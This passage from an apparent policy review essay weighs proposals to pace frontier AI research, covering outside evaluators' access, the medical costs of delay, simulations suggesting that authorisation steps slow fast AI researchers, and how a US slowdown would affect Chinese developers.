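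Inspectors inside a cooperating company have a simpler job. Amodei wants every leading developer to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic has begun doing so. Evaluators could then see what the chips are running and ask the staff why. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that outsiders with such access can learn a lot about the pace of research, even if the public can't check their conclusions. But evaluators who work at known companies won't discover a secret laboratory, and they still need a rule for telling capability research from safety research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* deliberately doesn't specify where that boundary lies.

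### The case against limits

Slower progress also delays any benefits from AI. Amodei, who favours slowing down, says his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If so, each year of delay would lead to more deaths. The number would depend on the type of limit. A cap on new frontier models leaves existing ones available for medical research, whereas a cut in total compute could affect both new and existing models.

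In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan propose preparing for a slowdown without starting one yet. They report that more than 1,300 employees of leading US AI companies have asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. They recommend steps that would do little harm if the fears turn out to be exaggerated. This approach lets the benefits of AI continue for now, but it assumes that governments will recognise when to slow down and act quickly enough.

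Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, thinks these limits have the wrong target and would instead restrict what AI systems may do and which secrets they can read. In his simulations, agents of different intelligence search for useful discoveries, and each test takes the same time for all of them. In a digital setting, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten of the steps required slow authorisation, the advantage fell to 2.8 times. The argument is strongest for inventions that need physical experiments. Luuk accepts that purely digital work is harder to hold back, and much AI research is digital. Still, the result gives some support for requiring approvals during AI research, since they take as long for a fast AI researcher as for a slow one.

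The most common objection to limits is that they help whoever ignores them. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. A slowdown in the United States would therefore also slow Chinese developers, who would have less to copy. Giving up compute also sets a company back less than it seems to. If its compute grows 3.3-fold a year, losing half undoes about seven months of that growth and none of the company's past progress in algorithms. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' inputs would use up part of the American lead, but probably not all of it.

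That conclusion suits a modest slowdown better than a long one. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.
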